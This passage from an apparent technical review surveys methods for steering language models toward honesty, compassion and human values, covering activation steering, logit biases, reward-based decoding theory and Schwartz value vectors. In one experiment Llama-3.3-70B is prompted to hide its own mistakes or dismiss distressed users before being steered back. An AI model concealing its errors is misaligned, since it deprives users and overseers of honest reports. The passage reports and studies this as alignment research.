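Several repairs reduce the damage by changing fewer activations or changing them less. The two projection-aware methods in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (April 2026) first train a classifier to separate activations from good and bad responses. Let p be an activation's position along the steering direction v̂, and m the boundary between the two groups. If p is at or above m, the program does nothing. If it is below m, the program applies one of these:

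target version: h′ = h + (s − p)v̂

mirror version: h′ = h + 2α(m − p)v̂

The target version moves every low activation to the same position s, well inside the good group. The mirror version reflects each one across the boundary m when α = 1 and moves it further when α is larger. If m = 2, s = 6 and α = 1, an activation at −1 moves to 6 under the target version and to 5 under the mirror version. An activation at 1.9 moves to 6 or to 2.1, respectively. Both versions leave an activation at 3 unchanged because it is already above the boundary.

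To test this, the researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to hide its own mistakes or to be dismissive towards distressed users, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. A judge graded each response from 0 to 100. The MMLU columns show accuracy under the same steering.

| Steering | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
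| None | 24 | 94 | 82.2% | 25 | 88 | 82.2% |
| Fixed addition | 75 | 89 | about 69% | 78 | 87 | about 75% |
| Target version | 77 | 87 | 65.8% | 75 | 91 | 78.3% |
| Mirror version | 62 | 89 | 78.9% | 71 | 95 | 82.1% |

With a good system prompt and no steering, the model scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion.

The mirror version kept the most ability but restored less honesty than the others. When steering towards honesty, the target version lost more on MMLU than fixed addition did. On Llama, activations from ordinary exam questions often lay below the honesty boundary, so the target version moved them all the way to s, while the mirror version moved those near the boundary only slightly. A threshold therefore preserves ability on ordinary tasks only if their activations fall on the side that is left unsteered.

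In long conversations under the dismissive prompt, fixed addition raised the share of repeated four-word sequences within a response from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn. The mirror version kept that share stable.

Much of the control came from changing how the model processed the hostile prompt. Applying fixed addition only to generated tokens lowered the honesty score from 75 to 38 and improved coherence by only two points.

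### Keeping activations in their normal range

In-distribution steering limits the steering strength instead of choosing which activations to leave unchanged. Vogels and colleagues record activations from prompts where the model already shows the wanted behaviour and reduce them to their main directions of variation. They define the normal range as the region that contains 95% of those activations. For each new token, the method uses the largest strength that keeps the steered activation inside that region. If no strength can bring the activation inside, the method uses the one that brings it closest.

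In one dimension, suppose activations normally range from 6 to 14 and the steering vector has length 1. An activation at 3 gets a strength of 11 and one at 12 gets a strength of 2, so both end at 14. The method therefore steers as far as it can without exceeding the values that the model produces by itself.

The table averages results over six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A positive score is the share of missing behaviour that steering produced, so 1 means the behaviour appeared in every case. A negative score means steering made the behaviour less common.

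| Method | Single-token answers | Free text | Perplexity of free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution steering | 0.38 | 0.54 | 4.7 |
| MERA | 0.32 | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| Plain addition, strength 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| Plain addition, strength 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |

In-distribution steering had the largest effect, with slightly higher perplexity than plain addition. Its lead in free text came from two of the three behaviours, hallucination and a preference for short-term rewards. On refusal, plain addition at strength 1 did almost as well, with lower perplexity. Perplexity was the only measure of text quality, so the results don't show whether the answers stayed useful or the models kept their knowledge.

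### Scaling the strength by input

Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS) adds an adjustable gate to an existing method. At each layer, a small classifier estimates how closely a token's activation resembles unwanted text, and its output g lies between 0 and 1. With plain addition, the result is

h′ = h + gαv

A token with g = 0.02 gets 2% of the usual push and one with g = 0.9 gets 90%. For toxicity, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the gates on 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral ones. They then picked the strength that gave the least toxic text while raising Wikipedia perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. These are the resulting toxicity rates, without and then with the gate:

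| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Plain addition (CAA) | 13.7% → 8.6% | 4.5% → 3.5% | 14.2% → 9.8% |
| Selected attention heads (ITI) | 16.5% → 11.8% | 7.0% → 3.2% | 18.8% → 13.8% |
| LinEAS, which trains all layers together | 9.8% → 4.0% | 6.5% → 2.3% | 15.6% → 12.8% |

The limits hold the loss of ability roughly constant, so the benefit appears as lower toxicity. Under the same limits, MERA reduced toxicity on Gemma to 4.6% and kept nearly all of the model's MMLU score. In the tests by Vogels and colleagues, where MERA collapsed, they had set its threshold on a collection of text messages and then used the same threshold for every task. The collapse may therefore reflect a badly calibrated strength more than a flaw in the method.

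The gate protects unrelated text better than the text it steers. In one demonstration, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas. When the prompt was the opening of a story about an old man and his sons, plain addition produced a passage about computer code, while the gated version continued the story. When the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, the gated version avoided the subject but wrote "He lives in the file". A toxicity classifier could count similar nonsense as a success, and measuring perplexity on Wikipedia sentences wouldn't detect the problem.

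### Multiple choice and free text

Many steering papers test control by checking which of two answers the model picks. Such a test can't detect damage to the rest of a response, because it scores only one token. The answer options also state the behaviour, whereas in free text the model has to introduce it itself.

Vogels and colleagues used the short-term reward data with both single-token answers and free text. On Gemma-2-9B, in-distribution steering and MERA each scored 0.92 on single-token answers but 0.24 in free text. Plain addition at strength 1 averaged 0.24 on single-token answers across the six models and 0.05 in free text. MERA's refusal scores on Gemma-2-2B differed even more, at 1.00 and 0.01, but those two tests also used different prompts.

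Multiple-choice scores can also understate control. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MERA scored 0.07 on the single-token version of the short-term reward test and 0.78 in free text. They overstated control in most of the short-term reward comparisons, but the gap varied too much for a developer to correct for, so a model that will write free text has to be tested that way.

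## Why a bias on tokens reaches values only indirectly

A fixed logit bias adds the same number to a token's logit whatever the question, but honesty is a property of a whole answer in its context. For example, whether "yes" is true depends on the question. A bias can make a model say "yes" more often, but it can't limit the increase to questions where "yes" is true.

Politeness is easier to steer with a token bias, because many polite words are polite in almost any context. An and colleagues say their token-bonus method, SWAI, targets properties that concern "not what a model writes about, but how it writes". On all three of their tasks, SWAI raised the share of words typical of the target class, while the shares of words typical of other classes stayed level or fell. These word counts are a poor measure of honesty, since a true answer and a false one can use almost the same words.

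In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) derive the best logit shift for any reward on whole answers, then work out when a fixed bias can equal it.

### The ideal shift at each step

Suppose that a reward r(y) scores each complete answer y, for example with 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false. The developer wants a higher average reward but doesn't want the model to change more than necessary. The aim is therefore to find the distribution q over whole answers that maximises

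average reward under q − τ · KL(q ‖ p₀)

Here p₀ is the unsteered model's distribution over answers, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from it. The number τ sets the price of departing, so a small τ allows a large change. The best distribution is

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z₀

where Z₀ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With τ = 1, the odds of any true answer against any false one rise by a factor of e, about 2.72.

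A language model writes one token at a time, so this result has to become a rule for the next token. Let x be the text so far, including the prompt, and v a candidate token. Adding up p* over all answers that begin with x and continue with v gives a total proportional to P(v | x) · Z(x, v), where

Z(x, v) = average of exp(r/τ) over the unsteered model's continuations after v

The ideal next-token probabilities are therefore the model's own probabilities multiplied by Z(x, v) and rescaled. In terms of logits,

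z′(v) = z(v) + log Z(x, v)

Sampling with this shift at every step reproduces p* exactly.

The shift depends on what is likely to follow the token, even if the token is neither true nor false by itself. Suppose 80% of the continuations after one candidate token are true, but only 20% of those after another. With τ = 1, Z is 0.8e + 0.2 = 2.37 for the first token and 0.2e + 0.8 = 1.34 for the second. The ideal shifts are 0.86 and 0.30, which raise the odds of the first token over the second by a factor of 1.77.

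The formula has a longer history in reinforcement learning, and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same token-by-token rule. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses a similar quantity, the expected reward if the unsteered model finishes the answer. This differs from log Z when the reward is uncertain. For example, a token that leads to a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise has an expected reward of 0.5 but a log Z of 0.62 at τ = 1.

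### When a fixed bias is enough

A fixed bias b(v) can equal the ideal shift only if log Z splits into two parts:

log Z(x, v) = b(v) + c(x)

The term c(x) may change with the context because it adds the same amount to every token's logit, which the softmax cancels. But the differences between tokens must be the same in every context. If "yes" is worth one point more than "no" after one question, it must be worth one point more after every question.

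Honesty fails this condition even in a small example. Suppose answers are one token long, "yes" is true in context A and "no" is true in context B. The unsteered model gives each answer a probability of 50%, the reward is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and τ = 1. The ideal shift adds 1 to "yes" in A and 1 to "no" in B. The table compares this shift with a fixed bias of 1 on "yes".

| Context | True answer | True answers, no shift | True answers, ideal shift | True answers, fixed bias |
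|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| B | No | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| Average | | 50% | 73% | 50% |

Changing the size of the bias doesn't help. Whatever it adds to the probability of a true answer in A, it takes away in B, so the average stays at 50%.

Now suppose the reward is 1 whenever the reply includes "please", and the model would include it half the time in both contexts. The ideal shift adds 1 to the logit of "please" in both contexts, so a fixed bias of 1 matches it and raises the share of rewarded replies to 73% in each.

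A fixed bias can still raise an honesty score if the test is unbalanced. If "yes" is the true answer to 70% of the questions, a bias of 1 toward "yes" lifts the share of true answers from 50% to 59%, and a very large bias lifts it to 70% by making the model answer "yes" to everything. On a balanced test, the score would stay at 50%. A developer who tunes a bias on one set of questions could easily mistake a gain that comes from the base rate for honesty.

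Most models also distinguish harmful from harmless requests better than chance before anyone steers them, and a fixed bias can make use of that. Suppose a model opens with "Sorry" for 50% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. A bias of 3 on "Sorry" multiplies its odds by about 20, which raises the refusal rate to 95% on harmful requests and 51% on harmless ones. The bias adds 3 to the log-odds in both cases, so the gap between them stays the same. This lowers the model's threshold for refusing, which may be what an operator wants if the model is too permissive, but separating the two kinds of request more sharply requires a shift that differs between them.

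### A guaranteed gain, and when the guarantee fails

In practice log Z rarely splits exactly, so Cohen and colleagues also bound the effect of a mismatch. At each possible text so far, take the difference between log Z and the fixed bias for every token, remove the best constant c(x), square the remaining differences, add them up and take the square root. Let ε be the largest value this can reach. For rewards between 0 and R and answers of T tokens, they prove that

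gain in average reward ≥ (V₀/R)(1 − e^(−R/τ)) − Rε√(T/8)

V₀ is the variance of the reward among the unsteered model's answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The V₀ term is a lower bound on the reward the ideal shift would gain. It is zero if all the answers to each prompt earn the same reward, since there are then no better answers to favour. The ε term is an upper bound on the reward lost by using a fixed bias instead of the ideal shift. It grows with the length of the answer because small errors in the probabilities at each step can add up.

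With R = 1, τ = 1, V₀ = 0.25 and T = 200, the ideal shift gains at least 0.25 × 0.632 = 0.158, and the mismatch reduces that gain by at most 5ε. The bound therefore guarantees an improvement only if ε is below about 0.032. This is a generous example because it uses the highest possible variance for a reward of 0 or 1. With answers of 1,024 tokens, the limit on ε falls to 0.014. The mismatch also includes every token in the vocabulary. Llama 3.1 has 128,256 tokens, so if all of them contributed equally to an ε of 0.032, each would be off by only 0.00009.

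A negative result from the formula doesn't prove that a fixed bias fails, because the formula gives only a lower bound on the gain. In the yes-or-no example, the bias of 1 on "yes" has an ε of 1.41 and T is 1, so the bound is −0.34, but the actual change is 0. In the "please" example, ε is 0, so the bound is 0.16, and the actual gain is 0.23.

The bound gets much looser for long answers. Suppose that a 200-token answer contains a single yes-or-no decision with the same mismatch and that every other token needs no shift. The formula applies the worst mismatch to all 200 steps and gives −6.9, although a reward between 0 and 1 can't fall by more than 1. So the theorem shows that a fixed bias is safe when the ideal correction is nearly the same everywhere, but it gives little information about how badly the bias does otherwise, which has to be measured in experiments.

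### What a learned bias promoted

To find a good fixed bias, Cohen and colleagues let the unsteered model answer many questions and reward each answer. They then estimate the average Z for each token, as if someone had inserted the token at a random point in a random answer:

Ẑ(v) = average over sampled positions of [exp(r/τ) / P(v | x) if the token there is v, and 0 otherwise]

Dividing by P(v | x) corrects for the fact that the model mostly produces a token in contexts where that token is likely. The bias is the logarithm of Ẑ(v) plus a small constant, centred so that the average over the vocabulary is zero. The constant limits the influence of rare tokens, for which the estimate is noisy. If a token with a probability of 0.001 appears once in a rewarded answer, it counts a thousand times as much as one appearance of a token with a probability of 1.

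The method needs only answers, rewards and token probabilities, not gradients or access to the model's weights. Its weakness is the averaging. In the yes-or-no example, the average Z is (e + 1)/2 = 1.86 for both "yes" and "no", so both get the same bias and nothing changes.

To reward accuracy, Cohen and colleagues chose the reward r so that exp(r/τ) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Z(x, v) is then the probability that the model reaches the correct answer after writing v. FUDGE trains its classifier to estimate such a probability separately for each text, whereas the fixed bias uses one average per token. The theorem does not cover this reward, because it is minus infinity for wrong answers.

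With the bias, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on 5,000 competition problems from the MATH collection rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, about 140 more correct answers. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, so this gain is probably real. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the gain was smaller and could be due to chance. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but the test had only 45 questions, so the model answered 13 correctly instead of 10. With LoRA fine-tuning, which can adapt to context, it answered 14 correctly.

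The starting score on MATH was below the 48.6% that Cai and colleagues measured for the unsteered 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. Their prompts and settings were different, but the gap suggests that the model lost many points in Cohen and colleagues' test for reasons other than its mathematical ability. For example, the checker counted an answer as wrong if it couldn't extract a final result. A bias could therefore raise the score by improving the form of the answers.

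Cohen and colleagues measured the average change in each token's log-probability at the places where the steered model wrote it. Only 137 tokens gained probability, while 5,602 lost some. The largest gains included the end-of-text marker and the word "Problem", at which the program was set to stop generating. They also included "Answer", "Since", "Compute", "let" and the digits 1, 2 and 3. These tokens help to lay out and cleanly end a solution to almost any problem.

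The tokens that lost probability often lead away from the answer. They include "Question", "Lesson" and "Examples", which tend to open a new exercise or a page of teaching material, and names such as "Alice" and "Brian". The bias did not lower the logits of most of these tokens by much. They lost probability because it raised the logits of competing tokens.

Some effects had little to do with good mathematics. "Equation" and "calculus" became less likely, apparently because they often began long detours. "Thanks", "Please" and "sorry" also became less likely, though only slightly on average, so a developer who trains a bias for correct mathematics could also make the model a little less polite. The bias also promoted "Keywords" and the number 453, probably because of accidents in the data.

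Cohen and colleagues also trained biases to shorten answers. The table gives the average number of tokens per answer on MATH. For both methods, they chose settings that kept accuracy on a validation set close to the unsteered model's.

| Model | No shift | Fixed bias | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 316 | 299 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 941 | 864 | 466 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,018 | 1,018 | 276 |

The bias shortened answers by 5% on Gemma and 8% on Llama. Qwen's answers still averaged 1,018 tokens, just under the limit of 1,024, so the limit must have cut off nearly all of them. LoRA shortened answers far more on every model, and on Gemma it left little more than the result.

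An end marker ends the text in any context, so a fixed bias can make answers shorter, but whether a given point is a good place to end depends on the text. When Cohen and colleagues strengthened the bias toward brevity, answers first got shorter without losing accuracy, then began to stop too early. The bias also made "Check" less likely, which saves tokens when the answer is already right but removes a chance to catch an error when it is wrong.

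Sinii and colleagues reached a similar result with a different training method. Their last-layer vector, which acts much like a fixed bias, mainly made certain opening words more likely, and training on a second dataset promoted the same words. This can raise a benchmark score substantially by starting the model on an approach it can already carry out. Good openings are much the same across mathematics problems, but no opening word makes an answer honest as reliably.

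### How often reward training changes the logits

If the ideal shift were nearly the same everywhere, training a model on rewards would change its prediction for a given token by about the same amount in every context. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B with those of two versions that other teams had trained on rewards to solve problems with checkable answers, one with the SimpleRL recipe and the other with DAPO.

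On answers to the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, training hardly changed the probabilities at more than 98% of positions with SimpleRL and 83% with DAPO. The word "the" was among the most frequent tokens at positions with large changes, but the change was small at most of its occurrences, so the token alone didn't determine the shift. A fixed bias on "the" would apply at every position, including those where training hardly changed the probabilities.

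The few large changes had a strong effect on accuracy. In one test, the team let the original model write but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two disagreed strongly. With SimpleRL, replacing 3.9% of the tokens, about 38 per answer, raised accuracy from 8% to more than 25%, which matched the trained model. In the opposite test, the trained model wrote, and restoring the original model's choices at about 5% of positions reduced accuracy to roughly 8% again. Most of the tokens that lowered accuracy looked reasonable to a human reader, and they did their damage by changing the text that followed.

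Changes were largest on average near the start of an answer and rose slightly again towards the end. This may be why a fixed bias picks out opening words and stop tokens, because a similar correction suits many problems there. Large changes also appeared throughout individual answers, but their positions varied between answers, so a fixed bias can't target them.

The comparison is only indirect evidence about log Z, because neither trained model exactly matches the ideal one and DAPO doesn't penalize moving away from the original model. It also concerns correct mathematics, not honesty. But a developer would expect honesty to depend on context at least as much, since the same claim can be true in one conversation and false in another.

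### Everything a model writes passes through the logits

A serious objection to this argument is that a model's output consists only of tokens, and the logits determine their probabilities. An honest model must therefore have different logits from a dishonest one, so changing the logits should be able to produce honesty.

The objection is correct, and Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove a general version of it. Take any distribution over whole answers that have a maximum length, provided that it gives every answer some probability. Exactly one set of next-token probabilities produces it. If a reward r(x, v) scores each token in its context, the matching logits q satisfy

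q(x, v) = r(x, v) + log Σᵤ exp q(xv, u)

where xv is the text after adding v and the sum runs over all possible next tokens u. For a token that ends the answer, only r remains. If the reward applies to whole answers, r is zero until the last token, and the sum carries its value back to the earlier ones. A context-dependent logit shift can therefore express honesty, or any other value that one can write as a reward on answers.

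The shift is hard to compute. The formula works backwards from the end of the answer, so an exact calculation has to cover every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and only three tokens left to write, there are about 33 trillion continuations. A program could sample some of them instead, but that is also slow. To compare 20 candidate tokens using 10 continuations of 200 tokens each, it would have to generate 40,000 tokens to choose one.

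Practical methods therefore train a model to predict the value of an unfinished answer, as *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* does. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) refines such a predictor over several rounds. Training a predictor can be expensive, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes that some developers instead apply the reward for finished answers directly to unfinished ones.

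That shortcut can go wrong. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only to compare complete answers may give arbitrary scores to partial ones, because its training doesn't constrain those scores. A reward model could score finished lies correctly and still give no useful guidance on the first word. The paper proposes training on partial answers too, each with the label of the complete answer it came from.

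A second prompt, such as an instruction to be honest, avoids the need for a separate predictor. The difference between the logits with and without the instruction varies with the text, so it could in principle have the right pattern. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) gives a condition for checking this. If P* is the ideal next-token probability, then over a complete answer y

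Σ log [P*(v | x) / P(v | x)] = r(y)/τ − log Z₀

The changes in log-probability must add up to the answer's reward minus a constant that is the same for all answers to the prompt. In the yes-or-no example, the true answer goes from 50% to 73%, which raises its log-probability by 0.38, and the formula gives the same value, 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. The changes produced by a second prompt need not add up in this way. If the instruction to be honest mainly makes the model sound cautious, these changes will favour cautious answers, including false ones.

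In each of these methods, the judgement of what is honest comes from a source other than the logits, which may be a person who labels answers, a program that checks them, a reward model or the model's own response to an instruction. The ideal shift reproduces that judgement, including its mistakes. If a grader wrongly marks "yes" as true in context B, the formula that raised true answers to 73% raises the false one to 73% instead.

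## Whether activations and prompts give a more direct hold on values

Unlike a fixed logit bias, a steering vector or a written prompt can favour different words in different situations. Either could therefore change a value such as kindness, but an experiment still has to show that the value changed, not just the words or answers that usually go with it.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Many of these experiments use a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. Schwartz defined values as stable, abstract goals that guide people across situations, and named ten: universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. The ten form a circle in roughly that order. Neighbouring values have compatible aims, so people who value achievement often value power too, while values on opposite sides conflict, as benevolence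 and achievement do. Later versions divide the circle into 19 or 20 narrower values. Researchers measure a person's values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents read descriptions of people and rate how similar each one is to them.

Schwartz's circle of ten values helps test steering because it predicts side effects. A vector for benevolence should also strengthen universalism and weaken achievement. If it strengthens all ten values equally, it probably captures something other than benevolence. Honesty is not one of the ten, so the results apply to honesty only by analogy.

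### From detecting a value to changing a choice

A direction that detects a concept may give no control over it, so Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested both detection and control in *BACH-V*, using six open models and ten values they chose, including equality, curiosity, courage and rest. For each value, they trained a linear probe on short explanations of sentences, half of which concerned the value, and used the probe's weights as a steering vector.

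The probes also gave higher scores to stories and decisions that involved the matching value. Steering changed how often the models judged a concrete event relevant to the value and how often they chose the action that fitted it. It did not change how they judged abstract explanations, where the average probability of "relevant" stayed near 50%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may be stable anchors inside the model, but the choice of test items could explain this stability more simply. The models were already nearly certain about most of the abstract explanations, whereas the researchers had removed such cases from the concrete tests. Steering of a given strength hardly changes a probability that is already close to 0 or 1.

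A probe could also have learned partly to detect the value's name, because every relevant training sentence had to contain it and the irrelevant ones had to avoid any reference to the value. The transfer to stories is encouraging because a pure word detector would fail on a story that showed curiosity without naming it. The choices between actions are better evidence of control than the relevance judgements, although picking one of two listed options is still very different from carrying out a task.

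### Vectors that follow the circle

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues tested in *Steering Geometry* (September 2026) whether steering vectors reproduce Schwartz's circle. They built vectors for 20 values from questions with two answers, one that expressed the value and one meant to be neutral. They subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each vector and compared the results in pairs. If 20 values are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are 18° apart, so the theory predicts a cosine similarity of 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

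The table shows the rank correlation between the measured and predicted similarities. The gain is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model picked the answer that expressed the target value.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B: correlation | Qwen3.5-9B: gain | Llama 3.1 8B: correlation | Llama 3.1 8B: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features (SAS) | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
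| Difference of means (CAA) | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| Rotation (SphericalSteer) | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| Several small steps (ODESteer) | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| Trained on preferred answers (BiPO) | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| Trained on answer probabilities (OPT) | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| Approximate training step (COLD-Steer) | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

The first four methods start from differences between activations, while the last three aim directly at the wanted answers. On Qwen, OPT gained almost as much as SAS, although OPT's vectors showed no significant trace of the circle. A vector can therefore produce the right answers for one value without capturing how that value relates to others. But on Llama, three of the activation-difference methods gained more than twice as much as any of the last three.

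Abootorabi and colleagues also steered towards each value and measured the effect on the other 19. After they corrected for vectors that were strong in general and values that were easy to steer, the effects of the activation-difference methods tended to follow the circle, strengthening neighbouring values and weakening opposite ones. The methods aimed at the answers showed almost no such pattern. A developer who steers towards one value should therefore expect others to change, and those changes are more predictable with the activation-difference methods.

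A correlation of 0.51 leaves about three-quarters of the variation in the rankings unexplained. Some of the agreement may come from the data, because many arguments had several value labels and related values could share examples. Using mainly examples with one label lowered the correlations but kept the difference between the two groups of methods. Rewording every question and answer did the same, which makes a shortcut based on exact wording unlikely. But arguments for related values may also be about similar topics, and rewording doesn't change that.

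The gains are harder to interpret than the correlations. Most of the answers that expressed a value supported the proposal in the question, while the "neutral" ones raised practical or factual objections. A vector for agreeing with proposals could therefore have raised the score for all 20 values. Subtracting the average vector removes this shared effect from the correlations but not from the gains. The circular pattern was also weaker in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, where the correlation fell to 0.33 for SAS and 0.24 for the difference of means.

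### Separating one value from another

Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, found that vectors for 21 organisational values, such as innovation, confidentiality and integrity, shared a large component. They first contrasted answers that followed all the values relevant to a workplace scenario with answers that broke them all. The resulting vectors were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.94.

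To see how little of such a vector is specific to its value, suppose that each one is the sum of a shared part of length L and a specific part of length s, and that all these parts are at right angles. The cosine similarity between two vectors is then

L² / (L² + s²)

A similarity of 0.94 gives s = 0.25L, so the specific part of each vector is a quarter as long as the shared part. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average, which can reveal structure in the specific parts. But ordinary steering adds the whole vector, so most of the change to the activations would be the same whichever value the developer chose.

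VIAS tries to isolate each value by generating two answers to the same scenario, one from a prompt that lists all the relevant values and one from a prompt that leaves out the target value. It keeps the pair only if a judge model finds that the first answer follows the target value, the second doesn't, and both follow at least half of the other values. The average absolute cosine similarity fell to 0.09 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.10 for Mistral-7B, but only to 0.45 for Phi-3.5-mini.

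These more distinct vectors still didn't control each value separately. Mittal and colleagues divided the average change in the target value by the average absolute change in the others, and got ratios of 0.45 for Phi, −0.14 for Mistral and −0.53 for Qwen. The negative ratios mean that steering Mistral and Qwen towards a value made them follow it less often on average. In all three models, the other values changed more than the target did.

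VIAS was more useful for increasing compliance in general. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the judge found that the model followed every relevant value.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60.8% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| Written prompt listing the values | 67.4% | 72.1% | 60.5% |
| LoRA | 63.8% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| VIAS vector | 62.4% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
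| VIAS vector and prompt | 69.6% | 75.2% | 72.6% |

The same combined vector steered every scenario, so these gains don't depend on picking out the values that mattered in each one. Using the vector with the prompt was clearly better than the prompt alone on Phi, but the improvements on Qwen and Mistral could be due to chance.

### Separate drafts for separate values

Another way to handle several values is to steer towards one at a time. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) starts with 31 values, including Schwartz's ten. A classifier picks the six most relevant to a request, and a steered model writes a separate comment for each. An unsteered main model then combines the comments into an answer.

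VISPA sets the steering strength with a linear probe for each value. If the probe has weights w and offset b, and P₀ is the required confidence, the smallest sufficient push along w is

ε = max(0, [log(P₀/(1 − P₀)) − w·h − b] / ‖w‖)

The rule leaves an activation h unchanged if it already passes the threshold. This assumes that satisfying the probe is enough to express the value, which is uncertain because the features a probe uses to detect a value may not control whether the model expresses it.

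One test used health scenarios with lists of the values at stake. The table shows the share of those values that answers covered on average, as judged by a language-inference model. Ethos is a prompting method in which the model plays several roles. In one control, VISPA steered towards six random values, and in the other it used random vectors instead of the value vectors.

| Main model | Plain | Ethos | VISPA | Random values | Random vectors |
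|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8% | 23.1% | 35.9% | 34.0% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9% | 25.4% | 30.7% | 28.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4% | 44.3% | 36.5% | 36.8% | 25.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3% | 42.7% | 37.9% | 35.4% | 20.4% |

Random vectors did much worse than the value vectors, so the directions mattered. Randomly chosen values did almost as well as the selected ones, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discussing the scenario from several moral angles, regardless of which. Role-playing prompts covered more values than VISPA on both Qwen models.

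Another task required the main model to say whether a named value supported or opposed an action, or could do either. VISPA raised accuracy on Llama 2 7B from 34.3% to 49.6%. But it lowered the plain model's accuracy from 67.7% to 52.6% on Llama 3 8B and from 72.1% to 63.9% on Qwen2.5 14B. The steered comments reduced accuracy for models that could already apply the value named in the question.

### What written prompts can do

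A single line in the prompt can have a large effect on the values a model expresses. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, asked a 13-billion-parameter model to continue 1,000 dialogues, with either a neutral instruction or one to align the reply with a named value. Averaged over the ten Schwartz values, a classifier found the target value in 55% of cases with the neutral prompt and 82% with the value prompt. For self-direction, the figure rose from 37% to 84%, but for conformity only from 41% to 51%.

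The classifier examined the reply together with the turn before it, so some of the values it found came from the original dialogue. It was also unreliable, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.66 on its own test data. The prompt named the value, so the model could have raised its score by repeating related words.

Prompts can also reproduce Schwartz's circle of values. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly valued power, tradition or another Schwartz value, and then gave them the Portrait Values Questionnaire. When each of the ten prompts contributed the same number of answers, the models' maps of the values scored 74 to 84 out of 100 for similarity to the human map. So the circle isn't evidence that activations give better access to values than prompts do. Part of the match may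 come from language alone, since the prompts and the questionnaire describe the same values in similar terms.

Yehudai and colleagues also compared the links between values and behaviour in models with those in people, and found an average correlation of 0.59. But they measured behaviour mainly with questions about helping, charitable giving and everyday habits, so a model could report generous habits without giving anything up.

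### Vectors with and without a value prompt

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of vector for each Schwartz value. The model wrote answers under a system prompt that told it to prioritise the value, for the prompted vector, and without that prompt, for the intrinsic vector. GPT-4o-mini sorted each set of answers by whether they expressed the value, and the vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations.

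These are the average changes when Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B, measured across the ten values and five languages:

| Vector | Questionnaire, scale of 1 to 6 | Free-form answers, scale of 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without its overlap with prompted | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without its overlap with intrinsic | +1.62 | +0.52 |

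The prompted vector moved the questionnaire score by 44% of the scale's length but the free-form score by only 10%. The starting scores and scoring methods differed, so the two percentages can't be compared exactly, but they show how a questionnaire can make steering look much stronger than it is in free-form text.

The steered answers also differed in vocabulary. Frequent words included "achievement", "growth" and "goals" with the prompted vector for achievement, and "work", "project" and "high" with the intrinsic vector. A judge looking for achievement might reward the prompted vector's answers because they name the value.

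The difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors was similar across the ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476. Steering along the average difference made the model more reliably follow instructions about grammatical gender in translation. Prompted value vectors therefore seem to partly capture a general tendency to follow instructions.

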